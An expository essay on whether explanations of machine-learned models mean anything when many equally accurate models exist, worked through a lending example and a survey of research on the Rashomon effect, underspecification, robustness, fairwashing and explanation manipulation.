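# Are explanations of a model's decisions meaningful if the model itself is arbitrary?

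## What is explained, and what makes a model arbitrary

Explainable AI is research that tries to describe how machine-learned models arrive at their outputs. Much of the demand for it comes from decisions about people, such as when a bank scores a loan application or a hospital ranks patients by risk, and someone wants to know the reasons for the result. One difficulty is that the same training data usually allow many models that predict about equally well, and correct explanations of those models can contradict one another, even where all the models lead to the same decision. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) states that an explanation may describe its model perfectly, yet another training run could have produced an equally valid model with an entirely different internal organisation.

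Philosophers, statisticians and computer scientists disagree about how much a model's arbitrariness matters for explanations of its decisions. Part of the disagreement comes from the words "explanation" and "arbitrary". An explanation can be an account of the model or of the world, and people call a model arbitrary for different reasons.

### How a model is learned

A model is a function that takes recorded facts about a case, called features, and returns a prediction or score. In supervised learning, the kind of machine learning at issue in most of this debate, a developer starts from past cases with known outcomes, such as former borrowers and what they repaid. The developer chooses a family of candidate functions (all weighted sums of the features, say, or all settings of a given neural network) and a loss function, which measures the gap between prediction and outcome. Training searches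 the family for a function with low loss. Because a flexible function can memorise its training cases, the developer keeps some cases out of training and measures the loss again on those.

The data come from a phenomenon, the part of the world that the developer wants to predict. Here, that is who repays loans and why. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) separates five components: the system in the world, the dataset sampled from it, the function that approximates the data, the model that computes the function, and the optimisation procedure that fits the model. An explanation can be about any of them.

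Take a lender that records two features of each applicant, income (x₁) and account history (x₂). The lender rescales both so that zero is the average and one unit is one standard deviation. People with higher incomes tend to have better account histories, and the correlation between the features is 0.9. Suppose that repayment, on some suitable scale, really comes about in this way:

repayment = 2·x₁ + noise, where the noise has variance 4.

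Account history makes no difference once income is fixed, but the lender does not know that. It might end up with any of three models: P, which computes x₁ + x₂; Q, which computes 3·x₁ − x₂; or R, which computes 2·x₁.

No function of the two features can predict the noise, so the lowest possible expected squared error is 4, which R achieves. P's predictions differ from the predictable part of repayment by x₁ − x₂, and Q's differ by the same amount in the opposite direction. Because the features have a correlation of 0.9, this difference is usually small (its variance is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2), and P and Q each have an expected squared error of 4.2. One of them will do slightly better on any given test set by chance, but no amount of data will show that either is better overall. All three models are useful, because a lender that ignored both features and predicted average repayment for everybody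 would have an expected squared error of 8.

### Two kinds of explanation

The lender accepts applicants who score above −1. One applicant's income and account history are both one standard deviation below average, at (−1, −1). All three models give this applicant a score of −2, so the lender refuses the loan whichever model it uses.

A feature attribution explains the score by assigning each feature a share of it. For a weighted sum, the natural method is to multiply each feature's coefficient by the applicant's value for that feature. Since the average applicant has a value of zero on every feature, the product is how far that feature moves the applicant's score from the average applicant's.

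| Model | Formula | Expected squared error | Applicant's score | Share of income | Share of account history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | x₁ + x₂ | 4.2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Q | 3·x₁ − x₂ | 4.2 | −2 | −3 | +1 |
| R | 2·x₁ | 4.0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Account history counted against the applicant under P, for the applicant under Q, and not at all under R. The arithmetic is correct, and each row is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what its model does. For neural networks and other models whose formulas nobody can read directly, developers compute attributions after training with a separate method, which produces a post-hoc explanation. One popular kind, the Shapley value, averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be added. The lending example doesn't need a post-hoc method, so the contradiction in the last column cannot come from a faulty approximation.

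A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the input would have changed the decision. The applicant would have got the loan with an income just over one unit higher under P, just over half a unit higher under R, and just over a third of a unit higher under Q. The models differ more sharply on account history. Improving it by more than one unit would have secured the loan under P, changed nothing under R, and lowered the score under Q.

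Equally good models can disagree in two ways. Predictive multiplicity means that the models give different predictions for the same case, as P and Q can for applicants whose income and account history diverge. Explanation multiplicity means that the same case receives different explanations. The refused applicant's case shows explanation multiplicity without predictive multiplicity, a combination that several recent papers isolate. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) studies pairs of models that agree on outputs but may disagree on the reasons, and calls the result an "explanation lottery" for anyone who must pick a model. A developer who compares only the models' decisions can easily overlook this problem, because the decisions agree perfectly.

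### Why equally good models exist

The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this situation the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses to an incident report the same facts but tell very different stories about what happened. In Breiman's simplest illustration, an analyst looks for the best linear equation that uses five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and many of the resulting equations typically have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman gives three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, and it appears in two.

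Decision trees and neural networks show the same effect as linear equations. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data and grew a decision tree again, the new tree could look quite different and have almost the same test error. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that, as a result, statisticians who fit a model to learn how the data arose would be unable to determine which model generated the data.

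Later authors turned the observation into a definition. Fix a family of functions, a loss L and a tolerance ε, and let L* be the lowest loss that any function in the family achieves. The Rashomon set contains every function f in the family with

L(f) ≤ L* + ε.

In the lender example, the family consists of all weighted sums a·x₁ + b·x₂. Such a model's expected squared error exceeds R's by (a − 2)² + b² + 1.8·(a − 2)·b. With a tolerance ε of 0.2, the Rashomon set is an ellipse in the plane of possible weights, centred on R and more than four times as long as it is wide, with P and Q at its two tips. A stricter tolerance shrinks the ellipse, but for any ε above zero the set includes some models with a positive weight on account history and some with a negative one. The data do not determine ε. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, loosen the definition further, so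 that developers can count models as equivalent by any list of performance measures they choose, each with its own threshold.

*Why are there many equally good models?* (Parikh, 2026) groups the causes by what would remove them. The most familiar cause is finite, noisy data. A test set of 100 borrowers estimates the gap of 0.2 between P and R with a standard error of about 0.18, so it would put P ahead of R roughly one time in seven. With 10,000 borrowers this would practically never happen. Noise also has a less direct effect, which Parikh takes from earlier work by Semenova and colleagues. It increases the difference between performance on training data and on new data, so developers restrict themselves to simpler families of functions, where a larger fraction of the candidates tends to be near the optimum.

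Other causes remain however much data there is. If the lender never recorded something that affects both income and repayment, such as job security, different accounts of what leads to repayment can fit the recorded facts exactly equally well. Parikh compares this to partial identification in econometrics, where the data confine a quantity to a range that more data of the same type cannot narrow. Narrowing it requires either a different kind of data, from an experiment or a new measurement, or an assumption that the existing data cannot test. The shape of the loss can have a similar effect. A neural network's loss, as a function of its weights, has many separate low points that do not merge as the dataset grows.

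Correlated features fall between these cases. In Parikh's textbook example, two predictors have a correlation of about 0.99, and models that use mainly one, mainly the other, or a mixture have nearly the same error. More data will eventually reveal the small differences between these models, just as it will show that R performs better than P. But more data won't help a lender that has trained only P and Q choose between them, because the two are exactly tied.

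The remaining causes lie in the training procedure: the optimiser, the point at which the developer stops training, the family of functions, and the random seed. The seed is a number that starts a computer's random number generator and so fixes details such as a network's initial weights. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) measured the seed's effect by training pools of 100 networks on each of five standard datasets. The networks in a pool had the same architecture, data and settings, and differed only in their initial weights, the order of their training examples, which units were randomly switched off during training (dropout), or all three. On a dataset of clothing images, accuracy stayed close to 93%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points, whatever the source of randomness. On a dataset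 of spoken letters the spread was wider, up to 1.8 points around a mean of 86%. Varying the initial weights often gave fewer good models (a smaller Rashomon set) than varying the order of the data, but their predictions disagreed more, so the number of good models is a poor measure of how much they conflict.

Machine learning researchers also call this problem underspecification. A pipeline, the whole procedure that leads from data to finished model, is underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) compare this with a system of equations that has more unknowns than independent equations, and so has many solutions. They argue that a pipeline that responds only to held-out performance returns an "arbitrarily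 chosen predictor" from the good ones, even when one of the others has the structure the developer wanted. They tested pipelines for medical images, health records, language and computer vision, and found that models that differed only in their random seed could behave quite differently on stress tests. This variation suggests underspecification rather than a flaw in the data, which would have given all the models the same defect.

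The lending models show that models with similar errors in one setting can have very different errors in another. If the lender moves into a market where income and account history are uncorrelated, the expected squared error of P and Q rises from 4.2 to 6, while R's stays at 4.

Real credit data show a similar but rougher pattern. Parikh reports results that Rudin and colleagues obtained on a credit-scoring dataset from the company FICO by scrambling the values of one feature at a time. For boosted trees (a large sum of small decision trees), scrambling an external risk estimate raised the loss most, by 18%. For logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), the largest rise was 23%, from scrambling the share of available revolving credit that people were using. Parikh calls the model types' performance comparable. On the usual measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is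 perfect ranking, random forests scored 0.757, neural networks 0.792 and logistic regression 0.801. These three count as tied only if the tolerance is at least 0.044.

### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

Some of the decisions that go into a model are better grounded than others. Ganesh and colleagues call a choice intentional if the developer makes it deliberately and understands its effect. For example, a lender might forbid a good account history from ever lowering a score, which excludes Q. A conventional choice follows habit or convenience, as when a developer uses a neural network because everyone else does. An arbitrary choice has an effect that nobody can work out in advance, and the standard example is the random seed. Most real choices mix the three. Agreement between models may not be reassuring, because developers who all copy the same defaults will tend to produce similar models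 without having a reason for them.

The sense of "arbitrary" at the centre of the debate over explanations comes from the random seed. A model is arbitrary in this sense if somebody picked it from a Rashomon set without a reason to prefer it to the others. Suppose a lender trains P and Q, finds that they perform equally well, and deploys P because it finished training first. P is arbitrary, but it is also reliable, because its predictions match outcomes well enough to use. If the lender later found a good reason to prefer P, the model would stop being arbitrary even though its formula had not changed. This kind of arbitrariness depends on how the model was selected, so inspecting the model alone will not reveal it.

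A rule can also be arbitrary because it has no sound basis. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if the coach applied this rule with perfect consistency, it would do nothing to produce a winning team. The chapter takes the idea from *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022), which similarly treats a lender's or employer's decision as arbitrary when it does not serve the decision-maker's own aims. Model P is not arbitrary in this way, because it cuts the expected squared error from 8 to 4.2, which is what the lender wants from it.

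Finally, a model may be random or untrained, so it has no learned regularity for an explanation to find. Researchers build such models to test explanation methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared explanations of that network with explanations of one trained on the true labels. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to emotion. In the paper's equivalent for language models, a network with random weights processed 300 sentences from film reviews. Both a simple correlation analysis and a small classifier trained on the network's internal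 activity gave apparent evidence that the network represented whether a review was positive.

Results of this kind are evidence against an explanation method, or against careless use of one. They don't settle how to interpret differences between the correctly computed attributions of three trained, useful models. Readers can easily use "arbitrary" in two senses and mistakenly infer from "explanation methods produce convincing output for random networks" that "explanations of arbitrarily selected models are meaningless".

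### The thing to be explained

Philosophers call the thing that an explanation is meant to explain its explanandum. Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, argues that researchers disagree about what makes an explanation good partly because they have not agreed on the explanandum, and gives an incomplete list of candidates:

1. how the model produces outputs in the neighbourhood of one particular input;
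2. how the model turns inputs into outputs over its whole range;
3. why a particular input led to a particular outcome, and how to change the input to get a different one;
4. how the model captures real patterns in the data.

For the refused applicant, a local explanation under P describes how the score varies around (−1, −1), and a global one gives the formula x₁ + x₂. A counterfactual explanation gives the extra income that would have secured the loan. All three concern the model. An explanation of real patterns must also cover how the model relates to the world, and Hancox-Li observes that authors often assume they are explaining real patterns without stating that aim. The difference affects whether a statement is true. "A poor account history took one point off" is true of P, but it is false in the example if it is read as a claim that a poor account history makes people repay less, because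 only income matters there. Breiman had already warned that conclusions drawn from a fitted model are "about the model's mechanism, and not about nature's mechanism".

An explanation also depends on the contrast the asker has in mind. Räz starts from the idea that an explanation answers a why-question, and borrows the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?" The asker may want to know why Adam ate it rather than somebody else, or why he ate the apple rather than the pie. A refused applicant who asks "why?" can likewise have two contrasts in mind.

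"Why did the lender refuse me, given this model?" holds the model fixed and contrasts refusal with acceptance. Attributions and counterfactuals answer this question, and P, Q and R each yield a definite answer. "Why this model and not another?" contrasts the lender's function with others it could have used. If the lender uses P, predictive performance gives no good reason for choosing it over Q. The reason for choosing it over R may be that the test set was too small to show that R was better. Switching models would not change the decision for this applicant, only the reasons the lender gives for it. Räz points out that a contrast narrows the range of relevant answers and may exclude what needs explaining. An applicant who is told only how to change to satisfy a fixed model learns nothing about whether the lender should have used that model. Räz also holds that some requests for an explanation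 need no contrast. For a function as simple as P, the lender could hand over the whole formula.

General theories of explanation answer these questions differently. Causal accounts explain an event by citing its causes, as when we say that a window shattered because somebody threw a rock at it. Changing account history while holding income fixed would change the score that P computes, so account history is a cause of P's output, but the same change would not affect repayment. A causal account therefore allows a good explanation of the refusal to be a bad explanation of repayment. Pragmatic accounts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* associates with Bas van Fraassen, hold that explanation depends on the context of the question. An applicant planning to reapply and a regulator auditing the lender could then need different answers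 about the same refusal. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that such a theory lets almost anything count as an explanation if context may also decide what makes an answer acceptable. Räz accepts the milder kind of dependence on context and rejects the radical kind. The purpose of the request may settle which question the applicant is asking, but if the question is which nearby inputs would have reversed the decision, the answer must be based on where the model's boundary between acceptance and refusal lies.

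## The view that an explanation need only be true of the model in use

The inputs that would have reversed a decision depend only on the model that made it. According to one view, any explanation of a model's decisions likewise succeeds if it correctly describes what the deployed model did. On this view, it doesn't matter whether another model would have predicted equally well, or whether the model's formula matches how repayment really comes about. Hancox-Li rejects this as a general rule, but accepts it where people care only about a model's predictions or want to know how the model processed their data.

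### Accidental causes

The main argument for the view is that an accidental cause still explains its effect. If lightning strikes one barn when it could as easily have struck the barn beside it, the strike still explains why the first barn burned. The lender in the example deployed P because P happened to finish training before Q. Had Q finished first, account history would have counted for the applicant instead of against. But P was the model in use when the application came in, and it gave a score of −2 because both features were one standard deviation below average. The order in which the models finished training explains why the lender was using P, but has no bearing on how P arrived at the score.

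Many people who deal with a deployed model need this kind of fact. An applicant who plans to reapply next week, while the lender is still running P, needs to know where P's boundary lies. An engineer tracing a software fault needs to know which formula is running, because a fault that takes half a unit off every recorded income lowers P's scores by 0.5, R's by 1 and Q's by 1.5.

Considering other models can mislead an auditor. Suppose the law bars lenders from using account history, and P and Q both use it. The average of their attributions for the refused applicant is −2 for income and 0 for account history, the same as R would give. An auditor who saw only the average would clear a lender whose model used the forbidden feature.

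### Using explanations to tell models apart

If P, Q and R compute different things, a method that gave all three the same attribution would be wrong about at least two of them. On this view, differences between explanations show that the method is detecting real differences between models. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, call this principle model relativism. When two models in a Rashomon set reach similar predictions by different mechanisms, their explanations should differ, and a developer can then use the explanations to choose between similarly accurate models.

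Rawal and colleagues object to tests that compare every explanation with one fixed "right answer". In image recognition, evaluators often reward an explanation for highlighting the object in the picture, whether or not the model relied on it. A faithful explanation of a model that relied on the background would score badly.

*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) introduced an alternative, AXE, which scores an explanation by how well its highest-ranked features predict the model's output. For each case, AXE takes the top few features in that case's explanation, finds the cases in the dataset that are most similar on those features alone, and predicts the model's output from its outputs for those similar cases. The score is the share of correct predictions. AXE uses only real cases, so the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs cannot affect the score.

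This restriction is a defence against an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019. Two popular post-hoc explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, query a model on artificial variations of a case. The attacker builds a model that decides real cases by a protected feature, such as race or gender, but switches to a harmless "foil" feature when the input looks artificial. LIME or SHAP then ranks the foil as the most important feature.

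Rawal and colleagues rebuilt such models on one lending dataset and two criminal justice datasets. They wrote competing explanations that named either the protected feature or a foil as the most important, and checked which kind scored higher. The true explanation scored higher on AXE in all ten settings, with true explanations scoring at least 0.95 and foils at most 0.77. The researchers also tried two older scores, which measure how far the model's output moves when some of the features are altered. One failed in three settings and the other in seven.

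The test was fairly easy because each model decided real cases by a single feature. Correlated features would make it harder. If income and account history are normally distributed, AXE could reproduce about 87% of R's decisions from account history alone, even though R ignores it. Income would still score higher, but a feature that perfectly predicted income would tie with it.

### Models that explain themselves

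Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, prefer not to use post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions at all. A company might tell a rejected applicant that factors A and B led to the refusal when other factors did, or say that A and B were "important" without saying how the model used them. The applicant can't check either statement. Rudin and colleagues propose that companies use models simple enough to be their own explanations, such as a short decision tree or a table of points. Explaining such a model doesn't require approximating it, so the explanation is faithful and complete by design.

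Rudin and colleagues argue that simple models need not predict less well, because when many models are equally good, some of them are usually simple. Their argument assumes that every complicated model has a simple model within a small distance δ of it. If the Rashomon set, the set of good models, contains four non-overlapping balls of radius δ, then each ball contains a different simple model, so the set includes at least four simple models. The set tends to be large when outcomes are noisy, as loan defaults are.

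Their evidence includes credit data that FICO released for a contest in explaining black-box models. The organisers thought no model of these data could be both interpretable and accurate. An interpretable model that scores groups of related features and then combines the group scores classified 73.8% of test cases correctly, against 72.3% for boosted trees and 72.2% for an eight-layer neural network. A single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. These gaps are no larger than the variation between test samples, so the results support the claim that the interpretable models are as accurate as the others, but not that they are more accurate.

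The same reasoning does not apply when someone explains a complicated model after training it. A finished model's outputs contain no noise, so a simpler imitation will usually get some of them wrong. A simple model loses little accuracy when a developer is fitting noisy outcomes, but much more when the developer is imitating a fixed function. Rudin and colleagues confine their main argument to noisy data in tables. They allow exceptions for models that are 100% accurate, tasks where nobody needs a reason, and cases where there is no practical way to build an interpretable model.

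They also treat the many good models as a chance to choose well. Ordinary training returns one model, and a user who dislikes something about it has to reformulate the problem and train again. Newer algorithms list all the good models of a simple type, often in minutes. One of them, TreeFARMS, produced 1,365 good decision trees for predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and users can browse them in an interactive display. A lender with such a list could prefer R to P because R needs only one feature, and would then have a reason for choosing its model even if the test data did not show which was more accurate.

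Rudin and colleagues measure importance across all the good models to learn which variables matter for an outcome. They do not treat the explanation of a single model as a finding about the world.

### When another model takes over

Lenders retrain their models, so suppose the refused applicant follows advice based on P and spends a year improving account history by just over one unit, but the lender replaces P with Q during that year. Q gives the applicant a score of about −3, further below the threshold than before. Advice to raise income by just over one unit was equally true of P, and it would have worked under all three models.

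Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models*, measured how often counterfactuals generated from one neural network fail on another. They trained the other networks with the same settings but a different random seed, or with one training example changed. A counterfactual failed if the second network did not return the outcome the counterfactual was meant to produce. In the worst case, 94% of the counterfactuals failed. *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) reports a similar weakness in models that combine many randomly trained parts, such as random forests, even when the training data stay the same.

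Earlier researchers suggested asking applicants for larger changes, to move them well past the boundary. This works for linear models, which have only one boundary. A neural network's boundary has many pieces, and moving away from one piece can bring an applicant closer to another. Black and colleagues found almost no relationship between the size of the change and the failure rate. They had more success searching for points where the network's confidence is high and its output changes slowly as the input varies.

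A defender of the view can reply that the lender's advice was correct, and that the applicant mistook a description of P for a promise. The lender could make such a promise by agreeing to honour the advice for a year, even if it replaced the model. Without that agreement, an applicant who needs time to act wants to know about the lender's next model as well as its current one, so the view covers advice only while the model stays in use. But the remedy that Black and colleagues propose uses only information from the current network, so facts about one model can still be a useful guide to its successors.

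### Choosing a model for its explanation

Requiring explanations to be true is also a weak safeguard when a firm can choose among several true ones. Even one fixed model gives it some choice. Under P, the lender can truthfully tell the refused applicant either to raise income or to improve account history. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) warns that when several counterfactuals are valid, a firm can often pick one that leaves out a sensitive feature. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favours one demographic group for no good reason. The bank could tell rejected applicants that they would have got the loan with double the income, without mentioning that belonging to the favoured group would also have been enough. The applicants would not know that they had grounds to contest the refusal.

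The first experiments on this kind of abuse involved explanations that misdescribed the model. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) defined the practice as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. In their scenario, a company keeps using an unfair model and shows an auditor a fairer imitation of it. They trained random forests to predict high incomes from US census data and reoffending from Florida criminal records, and measured unfairness as the difference in how often two groups received a given prediction. Then they searched for short lists of if-then rules that copied each forest's decisions, penalizing lists that were unfair.

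On the census data, the best rule list matched 91% of the forest's decisions and cut the gap between men and women from 0.13 to 0.058. On the criminal records, the best list cut the gap between racial groups from 0.17 to 0.08 but matched only 75% of decisions. Explaining one decision at a time was easier. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected, each from a group of similar people in which it treated men and women differently. For every woman, they found a rule list that also rejected her but showed no gap in that group.

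Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether such explanations deceive people. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, which all the law students they surveyed had considered unacceptable. The model ignored past jail terms and missed court dates, which the students most wanted a model to consider. Each of 41 students then saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

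| What the students saw | Match with the model's decisions | Students who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and the preferred features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the preferred features | 98.2% | 88% |

Each percentage comes from only about ten people, but the differences are very large. Lakkaraju and Bastani also proved that an explanation can match a model's decisions perfectly while naming a different feature from the one the model uses, if the two are perfectly correlated. So "true of the model" has to mean more than "agrees with its outputs". On that stricter reading, the view rules out this kind of fairwashing, because the explanations misdescribe how the model decides.

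The problem is harder when a firm really deploys the model with the most attractive explanation, because everything it says about that model may be true. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) studied how easily someone could find such a model. They named the practice after p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those that give a statistically significant result. For each of 23 datasets, they trained a standard random forest and noted its most important feature. They then used software that automatically tries many kinds of model to look for more accurate models in which that feature was not among the top three.

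On about a third of the datasets, an hour's search for more accurate models found none that gave the desired explanation. On about another third, almost every more accurate model gave it. A second search, which aimed for both accuracy and the desired explanation, succeeded on 15 of the 23 datasets, and took under six minutes on 14 of those. In data on heart disease, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of height.

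Simulations showed that X-hacking depends on overlap between features such as income and account history. Sharma and colleagues conclude that if all the features are independent, nobody can change the explanation without changing the accuracy. They did not present any cases of X-hacking outside their own experiments.

The choice of software also matters. In *Equally Good, Yet Different*, Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026) compared two popular automated packages, AutoGluon and H2O, on 28 datasets. For each feature, they calculated the share of near-optimal models in which it was among the most important. Their score is one minus the largest such share. AutoGluon's scores were mostly close to zero at strict tolerances, and H2O's were much higher. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since they capped H2O at 20 models and did not measure importance in the same way for every model.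 A score of zero means that all the near-optimal models share at least one top feature, but a firm might still be able to move a different feature, such as race, out of the top ranks by choosing another of these models.

Choosing a model for its explanation can be legitimate. Rudin and colleagues recommend it, and a lender that switches from P to R so that account history plays no part in its decisions has changed how it treats applicants. The practice is riskier when someone uses the chosen model as evidence about the world, as with height and heart disease, or when a model that omits race relies on a combination of other features that reveals race.

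Hancox-Li worries that Rudin's strategy lets the firm choose the model. When many features are causally entangled, expert knowledge will rarely narrow the good models to one, and the firm can choose among those that remain by what looks good to customers and regulators. Hancox-Li thinks an experienced data scientist could be told about only the chosen model without being misled. But presenting one explanation to a lay applicant as the only one, when a hundred equally good models would have given other explanations, is "a form of miseducation".

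### Disclosure and audit

Defenders of the view can answer that the remedy for this kind of selection is to make firms disclose how they chose and let outsiders check. Sharma and colleagues suggest that firms and researchers register their analysis plans in advance, and that a reviewer with access to the data train many plausible models and plot the resulting explanations. A reported explanation at the far edge of that range would be a reason for suspicion. Woźnica and colleagues built their measurements into a free tool that shows users how much the good models differ. Rudin and colleagues note that where an algorithm can list all the good models of some type, an auditor can also check a firm's claim that no fairer model of that type was equally accurate.

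The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that fairwashing is possible even when the model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and does not inspect the model. The risk varies with the data. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) measures it by how much unfairness varies among imitations that copy a model about equally well, since fairwashing fails if every close imitation is about as unfair as the original. It found more variation on census income data than on criminal records.

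Letting people question the model may also help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more participants explore different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result is close to the 9.1% trust rate among students who saw the model itself.

These remedies require information that a description of the deployed model does not contain, such as which other models the lender trained and why it rejected them. Hancox-Li concludes that accountability has to cover the development process as well as the finished model. A defender of the view can agree and still maintain that the record of rejected models explains the lender's conduct, while the deployed model's formula explains the refusal.

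## The view that an explanation should hold across equally good models

If an explanation has to cover repayment as well as the lender's formula, the models that the lender trained and rejected matter in another way. P, Q and R imply incompatible claims about how account history affects repayment. Hancox-Li argues that such an explanation should hold across the equally good models. If only some of them support it, it is poor evidence about the world, however well it describes its own model.

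### Agreement as evidence

If the explanation must also cover how P relates to the world, anyone who relies on P's formula needs a reason to think it matches a real pattern. P's accuracy is not enough, because Q is just as accurate. For Hancox-Li, robustness provides that reason. An explanation is robust if several at least partly independent methods all lead to it.

The idea comes from the study of scientific models. In 1966 the biologist Richard Levins pointed out that every model in population biology simplifies. If models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably does not depend on any one of them. The philosopher William Wimsatt later argued more generally that we have good reason to consider something real when we can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. Hancox-Li takes the term "real patterns" from the philosopher Daniel Dennett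 and uses it for large-scale regularities. For Dennett, a pattern in data is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every point. Such a pattern need not be causal. If account history predicts repayment only because both are correlated with income, the pattern is still real.

Hancox-Li gives three reasons for treating agreement as evidence. First, a result that follows from several sets of assumptions does not depend on the points where they differ, which helps if some of the assumptions are doubtful. Second, a result that holds when the data change slightly probably does not come from small errors in the data. Third, several independent methods are unlikely to all fail. If a method has three steps, each with a 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one fails is about 27%. If three independent methods of this kind reach the same result, the chance that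 all three have failed is only about 2%.

In machine learning, each good model acts as a method, and the explanation is its result. If a low income counts against applicants in every one of hundreds of good models, that finding does not come from the choice of random seed. If account history counts for applicants in some good models and against them in others, a developer who reports one model's answer has no more evidence for it than for the opposite answer, although the disagreement does not prove either answer false.

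Scientists who use models to generate hypotheses have an obvious interest in this kind of evidence. Hancox-Li extends the point to developers who care only about prediction, because they use one version of a model to decide which data to collect and which features to combine in the next. A pattern that exists in only one of many good models is a poor guide for those decisions.

### What the good lending models agree on

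In the lending example, we can work out exactly which explanations are robust. If a model's coefficients are 2 + a for income and b for account history, its error exceeds R by a² + b² + 1.8ab. The tolerance is again 0.2. For any given a, this excess is smallest when b = −0.9a, where it equals 0.19a². Income's coefficient can therefore differ from 2 by up to √(0.2/0.19), or about 1.03. The same calculation applies to account history.

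| Quantity | Range with a correlation of 0.9 | Range with uncorrelated features |
|---|---|---|
| Income's coefficient | 0.97 to 3.03 | 1.55 to 2.45 |
| Account history's coefficient | −1.03 to 1.03 | −0.45 to 0.45 |
| Sum of the two | 1.54 to 2.46 | 1.37 to 2.63 |

The coefficient on income has the same sign in all the good models, but the coefficient on account history does not. For the refused applicant, at (−1, −1), low income lowers the score in every good model, by 0.97 to 3.03 points. A poor account history might lower the score by a point or raise it by a point, depending on the model.

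The total score is much more stable than its parts. Every good model gives this applicant a score between −2.46 and −1.54, so they all refuse the loan. A lender that reported a single joint share for income and account history would have a fairly robust but vaguer explanation. Some advice is robust too. Raising income by 1.03 units would secure the loan under every model in the set, but no improvement in account history would.

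Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, derive a general version of this result for ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum and adds a penalty for large coefficients. In their setting, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the applicant's value, so it changes sign between good models exactly when the coefficient does. If the features are independent, the good models' coefficients for a feature lie in an interval of width

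2·√(ε / (v + α)),

where ε is the tolerance, v is the feature's average squared value and α is the size of the penalty. With ε = 0.2, v = 1 and no penalty, this gives the ±0.45 in the table. The interval widens as the covariance between two features grows. Reversals are therefore most likely for features that vary little, that overlap with others, or whose best coefficient is close to zero. Brunet and colleagues also found contradictory explanations in real credit and insurance data.

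For two features with variance 1, correlation ρ and no penalty, each coefficient can move by √(ε/(1 − ρ²)) in either direction. At ρ = 0.99, as in Parikh's textbook example, that is about 3.2, and income's coefficient would no longer even have the same sign in all the good lending models.

### Describing the whole set

Disagreement between good models can be informative. Dennett accepted that the same noisy data may contain two patterns that are equally real. Hancox-Li similarly suggests that conflicting explanations may be different views of one phenomenon in which many features interact, and recommends methods that summarise these views.

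Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, first measure how much a single model relies on a feature. They scramble the feature's values, as in the FICO comparison, and divide the model's loss after scrambling by its loss before. A ratio of 1 means that the model does not rely on the feature. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio across all the good models. Every good model relies on the feature if even the lowest ratio is well above 1, and none relies on it much if the highest is close to 1.

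| Model | Reliance on income | Reliance on account history |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Q | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| R | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| All models within a tolerance of 0.2 | 1.5 to 5.1 | 1.0 to 1.4 |

These ranges correctly show that income is essential and account history is dispensable. But P and Q rely on account history to the same degree while using it in opposite directions. Scrambling measures how much a model uses a feature but doesn't measure the direction, which an applicant would want to know.

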